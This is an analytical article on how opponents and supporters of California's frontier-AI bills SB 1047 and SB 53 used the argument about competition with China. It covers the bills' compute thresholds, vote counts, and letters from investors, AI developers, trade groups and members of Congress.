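# The argument about competition with China in the fights over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

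## The two bills and the argument about China

The California legislature passed bills on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models in 2024 and 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, the narrower SB 53, exactly a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a California rule on AI developers is close to being a national one. The debate over the bills therefore included national questions, among them the rivalry between the United States and China.

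AI developers, venture investors and politicians argued that lawmakers should drop or weaken a rule on American AI developers because it would help China catch up or take the lead. This can be called the China race argument. Some supporters of the bills instead made a security version of the argument, saying that rules on American developers help the United States against China, for example by making American models harder to steal.

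### Frontier models and training compute

Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, especially one whose duties begin before a model exists, so the bills rely partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both set their compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, at 10^26 operations. A data center just big enough to count as a "computing cluster" under SB 1047, with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to perform that many.

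Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers release open-weight models (usually called "open source" in the letters of 2024), publishing the weights so that others can download, run and modify them.

### SB 1047 from February to August 2024

Wiener introduced California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) on 7 February 2024. That version covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks. It set no threshold for training cost. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one.

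A capability was hazardous if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; or other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that could not make the determination could train the model only with cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these measures. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost,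 excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The bill went through ten amended versions before the final votes. The cost test had been added by July, when Orrick (2024), a law firm, described a bill limited to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, has the wording that the legislature passed. This version had no benchmark test, and a covered model, the bill's term for a model subject to its duties, had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds by regulation, but the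 dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

The main duties in the final text were these:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against unauthorized access and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers.
- It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which covered training and every copy of the model under its own control.
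- It had to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full text on request.
- Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.
- From January 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year.
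- It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Several changes made the bill less strict than it had been in February. The ban on proceeding despite unreasonable risk now applied to using or releasing a model, but not to training it. The changes also removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, though a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the August amendments included new protections for open-source models and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

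The maximum penalties stayed at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, but they were now calculated from a smaller base, the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

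Open-weight developers still had a particular reason to worry, because the duty to take reasonable care against critical harms extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies on other people's computers. The shutdown duty, by contrast, covered only copies the developer controlled.

Two features of the final text bear on the argument about China. Neither the first version of the bill nor the last required developers to wait for a state official to approve a model, so licensing would not have delayed them. And where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevailed, which would have covered defense work. The legislature's findings at the head of the bill do not mention China. They open by stating that California "is leading the world" in AI innovation and research.

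### Dates and votes

The official history of each bill follows, as copied by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate voted twice on each bill because the Assembly had amended it.

SB 1047:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 21 May 2024: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
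- 19 and 22 August 2024: the Assembly amends it for the last times.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it.

SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but relies mainly on making large developers publish their safety practices:

- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces the bill.
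- 28 May 2025: the Senate passes it, 37–0.
- 12 September 2025: the Assembly passes it, 59–7.
- 13 September 2025: the Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 29–8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs it.

Some sources give different vote counts. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a same-day press release, put the Assembly vote on SB 1047 at 49–15, while the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows 48–16. For SB 53, the California Senate's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis for the final Senate vote, gave the Assembly count as 45–7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. Assembly members can change their votes after the count by unanimous consent, which may explain part of the difference. The journal for 28 August 2024 records one such change on another bill.

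Opposition in the Senate grew between the first and last votes, from one senator to nine on SB 1047 and from none to eight on SB 53. Roll calls do not record senators' reasons, so these figures cannot show whether the argument about China contributed to the increase.

### The four premises of the China race argument

A speaker can say "this bill helps China" in one sentence. For that sentence to be a reason to drop or weaken the bill, four things have to be true:

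1. The American lead over China in AI is small or fragile.
2. The bill would slow American developers by an amount that matters.
3. The bill would not slow Chinese developers equally.
4. Losing the lead would cost more than the harm the bill prevents.

Premise 1 needs a measurement, preferably of how many months Chinese models take to match the abilities of American ones and whether that interval is shrinking. The result depends on the models compared, since the gap between the best models on sale may differ from the gap between the best open-weight models, and outsiders can't measure either country's unreleased models. The claim that the lead is fragile needs separate evidence about what the lead depends on. A state safety law would hardly affect a lead based on better chips. But if the lead depends on weights that Chinese developers don't have, theft could end it, and a cybersecurity duty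 like the one in SB 1047 would help protect it. The security version of the argument starts from that possibility.

Testing premise 2 requires an estimate of how long a rule would delay American developers, which can then be compared with the gap in premise 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months. A rule that adds two weeks of testing to every release would cut the lead to five and a half months, but it would shrink no further because each model would still be only two weeks late. A rule that makes American developers 5 percent slower every year would do more damage, because they would lose about eighteen days of progress a year and the whole lead in ten years. If AI speeds up AI research, early delays could compound, which would strengthen the case against the bill. Critics who argue that a rule is a burden therefore also need to show how large the delay would be and whether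 it would grow over time.

The relevant burden is also only what the bill adds to existing practice and law. Developers already did some safety testing voluntarily, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, listed the existing California rule that makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", as IAPP reported. That is evidence against premise 2 from a company with money at stake, though Anthropic had helped to shape the amendments and was describing companies like itself. It has little bearing on a developer that publishes its weights and fears liability for what strangers do with them.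 The loss in that case would be models that are never released, which is very hard to estimate before a law takes effect.

Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because SB 1047 had no exemption for foreign companies. A "developer" was any person that trained a covered model, and "person" included any company, with no mention of where it was based. On paper, a Chinese company doing business in California with a covered model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The premise is stronger when it comes to enforcement, since the attorney general might not have been able to collect a penalty from a firm with no American assets. The cost test also supports the premise, because a developer in any country that matched the frontier for less than $100 million would have been exempt from the final bill, though the benchmark test in the February version might have covered it. The premise could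 be weaker depending on what the Chinese government requires of its own developers before release, and on how much those developers build on American open-weight models, because a rule that held back those models would slow both sides.

Premise 4 compares two uncertain losses. The first is the catastrophe the bill might prevent, weighted by the chance that it would prevent it. SB 1047 was aimed at mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so even a small reduction in the odds could be worth a good deal to someone who thinks such events are possible. The second is the loss from China taking the lead. To estimate it, the person making the argument has to say what China could do in first place that it could not do in a close second, and how likely the bill is to put it there. There is no track record for estimating either loss, so most of the disagreement comes down to judgment. An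 opponent who believes the bill would prevent no harm can easily accept premise 4, but does not need the argument about China, because a rule that imposes burdens and has no benefits is bad even without a rival.

### Loss to California and loss to the United States

Speakers often conflated two claims, that California will lose its AI companies to Texas and that America will lose to China. If a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States still has the company, its engineers and its models, and China has gained nothing. The second claim follows from the first only with a further assumption, for instance that the same people do worse work away from the Bay Area, or that companies would shrink or go abroad instead of moving to another state. Either assumption might be true, but it needs its own evidence.

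SB 1047 would also have given developers less reason to move than the Texas claim suggests. It would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever their offices were, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Austin would have had the same duties unless it also gave up the California market.

Office leases, payrolls and announced relocations can test the claim that companies would move to Texas, but they can't show how far behind Chinese models are. A federal law with the same duties as SB 1047 would remove the incentive to leave California for another state, but the argument about competition with China would still apply. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would address both objections only if Congress did not replace the state rules with comparable ones.

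## What investors and AI developers said against SB 1047

In August 2024, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, two prominent opponents of SB 1047, each made the China race argument in a few lines of a longer letter to Senator Wiener. Several trade associations also wrote against the bill that summer, but they warned about "other countries" or American leadership in general without naming China.

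The press reported a blunter version of the argument. Fortune (2024) wrote in July that opponents thought the bill could "let China take the lead in AI development". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in The Nation hostile to the bill's opponents, listed ceding "the US AI lead to China" among their warnings. Both attributed the claim to opponents as a group, so the signed letters are a better guide to who argued what.

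### Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August

Andreessen Horowitz had been campaigning against the bill since at least June, when it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* on its website. In this question-and-answer piece, Midha (2024) warned that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Wiener wrote to the firm on 1 July to dispute its public comments. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, sent a fourteen-page reply on 2 August, most of it about start-ups, liability and vague drafting.

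In that reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) brought up China twice. First, on the second page, Ramaswamy wrote that foreign competitors, above all Chinese ones, were "rapidly catching up" with the leading American models, and that this made it "the worst time" to put new burdens on the field. The only evidence Ramaswamy cited was a New York Times article of 25 July 2024.

The second mention came in a passage on California's economy, which warned of losing developers to "other states and countries—including China". Its footnote cites two executive orders, President Biden's of February 2024 on foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data and President Trump's of January 2021 on apps that Chinese companies develop or control. The orders show that two administrations regarded China as a security threat, which is relevant to how much losing its lead would harm the United States, but they are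 not evidence that an American AI developer would move to China because of a California safety law.

The firm's examples of companies turning away from California all involved other American states. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla moved their headquarters to Houston and Austin, respectively, and Apple announced in 2021 that it would open a campus in North Carolina. The employment figures in the same passage compare California with other American states and cities. They may support a claim that California is losing ground to Texas, but they are not evidence about China.

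None of the letter's seven headed objections to the bill is about China. The firm used China to argue that the timing was bad, but most of its case didn't depend on how advanced Chinese AI was. The firm also had a lot of money at stake, with investments in nearly 100 AI development firms by its own count. Lovely pointed out that these included OpenAI, and that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. These financial interests are a reason to check the firm's evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

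Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported Andreessen's observation that discussions of AI policy in Washington changed once China came up. He was talking about federal policy, about seven months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the remark is not about the California bill, but it shows that he knew the subject carried weight with politicians.

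### OpenAI and the argument for federal rules

OpenAI announced its opposition later, in a letter of 21 August signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The Assembly had amended the bill two days earlier, and OpenAI objected to the Board of Frontier Models in the amended text. OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China".

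The next sentence of the letter links to a Washington Post opinion piece by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. As Kwon summarized it, Altman had suggested that the United States might want to share AI technology with allies and the developing world, to align it with democratic values and keep America's lead in innovation. Kwon cited the piece for this proposal, not to show how close China was. Its web address dates it to 25 July, the same day as the article that Andreessen Horowitz cited.

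OpenAI's claim was different from Andreessen Horowitz's. Kwon did not write that safety rules for frontier models help China. He wrote that such rules should be federal, for three reasons:

- Federal agencies know more about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than a state attorney general does, and states that competed with them for scarce experts would weaken both.
- A "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, while a single federal policy would help the United States lead in setting global standards.
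- The balance between open and closed models is tied up with export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

The first reason is the strongest, because much of what the federal government knows about weapons is classified and California has no comparable agency. But it concerns competence, and would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. The patchwork argument is more relevant to competition, since conflicting rules slow developers down. In 2024, though, the conflict was mostly a prediction. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, described a Utah law on disclosing that users are dealing with AI and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither overlapped with SB 1047's duties to test models for catastrophic harms.

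A federal law with SB 1047's duties would have slowed American developers about as much as the state bill. Any advantage over China would therefore have had to come from uniform rules, better-informed regulators or lighter duties. OpenAI did not say which duties a federal law should contain. It pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and to three bills in Congress. OpenAI said the bills would back the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, widen access to AI research resources and pay for AI education.

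Other opponents also preferred federal action. Lovely quoted TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as saying that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the Republican platform adopted in July promised to repeal Biden's order.

Wiener said he too would prefer a strong federal law, and Kohler reported that he would welcome one that preempted SB 1047, but he didn't expect one. On 11 August he sent *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill. In it he wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". He also pointed out that Altman had recommended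 a licensing system to the Senate in 2023. Licensing would have been a heavier burden than SB 1047, which did not require official approval of models.

OpenAI compared SB 1047 with a federal framework that Congress had not written, while Wiener compared it with voluntary promises and an executive order that the next president could cancel. Whether the bill would have reduced the United States' lead over China depends on Wiener's comparison, because those promises and that order would have remained in place without it.

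### Opponents who did not name China

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter in June that more than 130 founders signed. The Markup quoted their warning that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the signatories feared the bill would hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", meaning competition between start-ups and large companies.

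Meta and Google wrote their own letters. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted his complaints about "standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Markup also quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google's comparison was international, but it was about where companies would want to work. None of the passages these outlets quoted from the Meta, Google and Y Combinator letters mentions China.

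Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, was among the best-known researchers against the bill. Fortune quoted him as saying that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. In his newsletter piece *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad*, Ng objected that the bill "stifles innovation and open source in the name of safety".

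Business groups and think tanks sent the legislature and the governor several more letters, none of which names China. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August (NVCA, 2024) and to Newsom on 12 September (NVCA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom on 22 August (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to him on 6 September on behalf of fourteen organizations, including TechNet. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, signed a joint letter with seven other groups in August. A group of think tanks and individuals had also written to the legislature (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*). The table shows what the letters contain on foreign competition.

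| Letter | On other countries | Where companies or money would go |
|---|---|---|
| NVCA, August | The bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI" | "other states or nations" |
| NVCA, September | It would push innovation "outside of California and our nation" | Tech hubs "both inside and outside the U.S." |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | It would "stifle positive U.S. advancements" | Not discussed |
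| California Chamber of Commerce | It "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI" | Tech hubs inside and outside the U.S. |
| NetChoice and others | Europe, as an example of regulation holding technology back | Not discussed |
| R Street Institute and others | The bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI" | "other states" |

The California Chamber came closest to naming China when it said that other countries "may not play by the same rules" as developers in California. Many readers would have thought of China, but the phrase fits any country with looser rules, and the Chamber offered no evidence about any of them.

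The letters were also not fully independent of one another. The NVCA's August letter and the R Street letter share a long sentence almost word for word, including the phrase about global leadership. The NVCA's September letter repeats a sentence from the California Chamber's letter, which the NVCA had signed six days earlier. Both letters claim that the bill would keep businesses from building technologies "that could protect against dangerous models developed elsewhere". This security argument presents American AI as a defense against foreign AI, but neither letter describes such a technology or explains how SB 1047 would stop anyone from building it.

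*Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom with 228 listed signatories, is about open source, investment and small businesses in California. In the signatories' comments printed below the letter, Rahul Sood, president of the start-up Irreverent Labs, asked the governor, "Who would you rather win, China or America?" Most of the other comments are about innovation, start-ups and open source.

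### How close China was in mid-2024

The article that Andreessen Horowitz cited was by Meaghan Tobin and Cade Metz of The New York Times. Tobin and Metz (2024) reported that China was catching up despite America's head start, and that open-source technology was an important part of its effort. The article, as reprinted in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, includes these examples:

- Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, had just made its video generator, Kling, available worldwide.
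- The start-up 01.AI had released chatbot technology that scored nearly as well as the leading American systems on common benchmark tests.
- A system from Alibaba had risen to the top of a leaderboard for open-source AI.

Another reprint, The New York Times' *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, quotes Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. He attributed America's lead to collaboration between companies and researchers, and said that "China could do the same thing".

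The article supports the claim that Chinese companies were catching up. But Tobin and Metz also reported that these companies were struggling to compete with OpenAI and Google, and that government censorship constrained them. Andreessen Horowitz left out both points. The censorship matters because it was a regulatory burden that American developers did not have. A fair estimate of the damage from SB 1047 would have compared the bill's burden on American developers with the one Chinese developers already had.

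The Markup also reported that China produced three of the six highest-ranked open-source models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. By this measure, Chinese developers were already about level with American ones in open-source models. The figure doesn't measure the gap with the best closed models, which companies like OpenAI and Google did not release for download. The Markup mentioned it in connection with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had helped devise the ranking. Stoica also co-founded the AI company Databricks and is the first name on the open letter asking for a veto.

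But evidence in Andreessen Horowitz's own letter suggests that American companies were ahead in training compute, the measure SB 1047 used to define frontier models. In a passage about compute thresholds, the letter cites data from the research group Epoch AI to show that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations in training. All three, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, are American. The list was not meant as a comparison of countries, and a Chinese developer might have kept its training compute secret or achieved similar results with less.

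None of these figures gives the gap in months. Converting a benchmark score into time requires knowing when an American model first reached the same score, and a leaderboard ranking can change overnight when someone releases a new model. The evidence supported Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the gap was narrowing, especially for open-source models, but it didn't show how large the American lead was. The firm's case looks stronger in hindsight, because by July 2026 the German broadcaster DW was describing China as only a few months behind in top-tier AI. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the gap narrowed without the bill becoming law.

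### The missing estimate of delay

The bill could reduce the American lead over China, however small it was, only by slowing American developers. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor OpenAI estimated how much it would slow them. OpenAI wrote that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation", and Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it would "hinder innovation and investment". The trade associations used similar language. The California Chamber did give a figure, a risk of "tens of millions of dollars" in lost future tax revenue, but that measures the effect on the state budget rather than on the pace of AI development.

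The lack of an estimate of the delay is partly excusable. Much of the objection was to legal uncertainty, for example about what "reasonable assurance" against critical harm would require, and a company can't easily say how long it will take to meet a standard that no court has interpreted. The missing estimate is not evidence that the delay would have been short. But some delays were easier to predict. OpenAI already tested its models before release, so it could have estimated how many weeks the bill's tests and annual audits would add.

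Stoica came closest to making a testable prediction. He expected that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The veto meant that nobody could test this. Even if the bill had become law and Chinese models had moved ahead, the law's effect would have been hard to isolate, since half of the top six models were already Chinese.

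Andreessen Horowitz also overstated the bill's immediate reach. It presented the three American models as exceeding one of the bill's thresholds, but that threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three models had used their computing power in original training, where the threshold was 10^26. As Lovely noted, the bill applied only to models that used more computing power than any known model at the time. Any delay would therefore have affected only later, larger models.

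But those larger models were not far off. The firm cited an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations for one model would reach 10^26 in about ten months. The firm was right that the bill would soon cover more models, although the $100 million cost test would still have excluded the cheaper ones.

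The letter is also unclear about which companies the delay would affect. Ramaswamy wrote that large software companies "have armies of lawyers to handle these compliance obligations" and that start-ups and open-source projects would suffer most. If so, the companies with the largest budgets, including the developers of the three models on the firm's list, would have coped fairly well. The bill could then have harmed America's position against China mainly by weakening start-ups and discouraging the release of open-weight models. Members of Congress developed the argument about open-weight models further. Andreessen Horowitz made a general case for open source but did not connect it to competition with China.

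The firm also listed the cybersecurity requirements among the bill's "expensive and burdensome" obligations. It said China might exploit AI against American national security, but did not consider whether better protection of model weights would make that harder, which was part of the security case for the bill. It also warned that hackers might exploit the shutdown mechanism the bill required. That objection has some merit, but the letter gives no example of such an attack on an AI model.

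### Whether developers could escape by leaving California

Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener disagreed about whether a developer could avoid the bill's requirements by leaving California. The firm wrote that the bill would not regulate developers outside the state, "allowing developers to avoid its burdens by moving out of state". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported a similar complaint in Y Combinator's letter, that companies outside California would not face the bill's thresholds. Wiener answered this argument in his letter to Lofgren, writing that the duties depended on "doing business in California", so a developer could avoid them only by giving up all business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

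The bill's text does not settle the disagreement between Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener. The firm was right that the bill's definition of a developer did not require doing business in California. Wiener's "doing business" test described how far the state's authority would reach in practice.

The firm concluded from the silence that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening commerce between the states far more than it benefited California. It also concluded that courts would not apply the bill to a developer elsewhere, because they presume a state law stops at the state's borders. For both points it cited *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised most of the pigs in other states. The result helps Wiener, because it shows that California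 can set conditions on products sold there even when companies make them elsewhere. But the pork law regulated sales, while some of SB 1047's duties began before training. A court might have enforced the duties that applied when a developer released a model to Californians, but not those that applied to training in Texas.

On Andreessen Horowitz's reading, a developer could avoid the bill by moving to Austin, so the bill could cost it no more than the price of the move. This weakens the claim that SB 1047 would help China. It also makes the firm's warning about losing developers to China hard to understand, since they could get the same exemption in Texas. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, made much the same point in a comment on the open letter. He said that Nous had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill, and that it was "MUCH easier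 to relocate to another state than another country".

If, as Wiener read the bill, its duties applied to every company that sold to Californians, a company could not escape them by moving to Texas, and the bill would in practice be a national rule for American frontier developers. That answers the claim that companies would leave, but it supports the argument about competition with China, because American companies could not easily avoid a burden that a Chinese company selling only in China would not face. How much this mattered would depend on how long the duties delayed American companies, which the opponents had not estimated.

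Wiener also wrote that opponents had wrongly predicted that companies would leave when California passed its data privacy law. The opponents' own figures support him to some extent. The California Chamber counted 35 of the 50 leading AI companies in the state, and the NVCA reported that Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020. But Andreessen Horowitz argued that earlier laws applied to products on sale, while SB 1047 applied to developers even if they never sold anything. That difference makes the privacy law an imperfect guide to how companies would have responded to SB 1047.

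A developer could also stay where it was and withhold its models from Californians. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California", and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This was the best evidence in either letter that regulation changes what AI companies do. Yet Apple and Meta kept developing AI in the United States, and European users went without the products. Developers that withheld models from California would have lost sales in a large market, which could have left them with less money for research. China would have gained only if the lost revenue slowed them down or if Chinese companies won the customers they left behind.

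## How members of Congress and state legislators took up the argument

Nine California Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. They wrote mostly about open-source models, how undeveloped safety testing was, and California's economy. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024), mentioned China in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state Assembly. In Sacramento, committee staff and lobbyists focused on costs, start-ups and open source.

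### From "U.S. competitiveness" to China

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she warned that the bill could have "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She didn't name any competitors, and the only foreign place the letter mentions is Europe, where Meta had declined to release some models because of regulation. Her main objections were that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

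Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on the bill that did not mention China or any other country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dated the statement to 13 August, and *Silicon Valley Reps*, an article on the San Jose website Opportunity Now, reprints it. Khanna thought the bill would be ineffective, would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses, and would "hurt California's spirit of innovation". He wanted lawmakers to start with labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust provisions.

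On 15 August, Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They said it posed "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quoted their warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, which Government Technology reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted more of the letter. None of the passages quoted in these three articles mentions China.

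Two other documents suggest that China was not prominent in the eight members' letter. When Lofgren and Eshoo cited the letter four days later, they mentioned its points about unsolved safety science, control of the physical tools for making weapons, and the incentive to keep models closed. *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi's reply for the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, addressed the members' claims about testing, open source, relocation and neglected harms without mentioning China.

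Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said in a statement the same week that California should lead in AI in a way that protects consumers, data and intellectual property, and that SB 1047 was "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit", the Los Angeles Times reported. Two weeks later, in a radio interview quoted in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, she called California "the birthplace of AI" and said it had a responsibility not to pass a bill that "does not do the job". On the day of the interview, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, cited Pelosi among the critics of a bill that it said "risks U.S. competitiveness as countries and a wide range of companies compete". In the quoted remarks, Pelosi talked about California's leadership and not about competition between countries, so CCIA may have added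 that point itself.

In the last substantive paragraph of their 19 August letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that all the evidence suggested the United States "currently leads China in AI development". They added that this lead was "by no means guaranteed", so "great care must be taken to avoid damaging innovation in America". None of the letter's eight footnotes supports the statement about China.

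In mid-2024, few people disputed that the United States was ahead of China in AI. Lofgren and Eshoo's more important claim was that the lead was fragile, but their phrase "by no means guaranteed" is true of almost any lead. They did not say how large the lead was or what it depended on. They also did not explicitly say that SB 1047 would help China, so readers had to infer it from their call for care. They did not estimate how much the bill would slow American developers or say whether Chinese developers faced burdens of their own. The same call for care would apply to a federal law, which both members wanted.

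They then argued that because AI crosses borders, the federal government would have to negotiate other countries' compliance with any rules. OpenAI's letter of 21 August also cited China in arguing for federal rules. California can't negotiate an AI treaty with China, but a state requirement to test models would not have prevented the federal government from doing so, and Congress could have overridden the state law if it got in the way.

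Lofgren and Eshoo had little need for the argument about China because they believed that the bill as a whole offered no "clear benefit for the public". They did support its whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

It is unclear where they got the point about China. Government Technology wrote that the eight members' arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and of venture capitalists like Marc Andreessen, whose firm had raised China with Wiener on 2 August. Lofgren and Eshoo credited the Science Committee's Democratic staff, and said their staff had talked to venture capital, academics, civil society, open-source developers and federal agencies. But Andreessen had noticed in 2023 that the subject was familiar in Washington, so the two members could easily have thought of it without his firm.

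After the veto, Lofgren did not return to the argument about competition with China. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should handle the issue.

### The open-weight argument

Lofgren's warning about American competitiveness came at the end of an argument about open-weight models, which she called open source. It has four steps:

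1. The bill would make a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused the model.
2. Developers would respond by no longer releasing open-weight models.
3. Smaller companies and researchers, who can't afford to train such models themselves, would lose access to them.
4. Most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science, so American AI would become less competitive.

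Her second reason for expecting harm to open source was that the bill would require "kill switches" that let developers turn off their AI systems at any time. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could switch off. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had made a similar objection in Fortune the day before.

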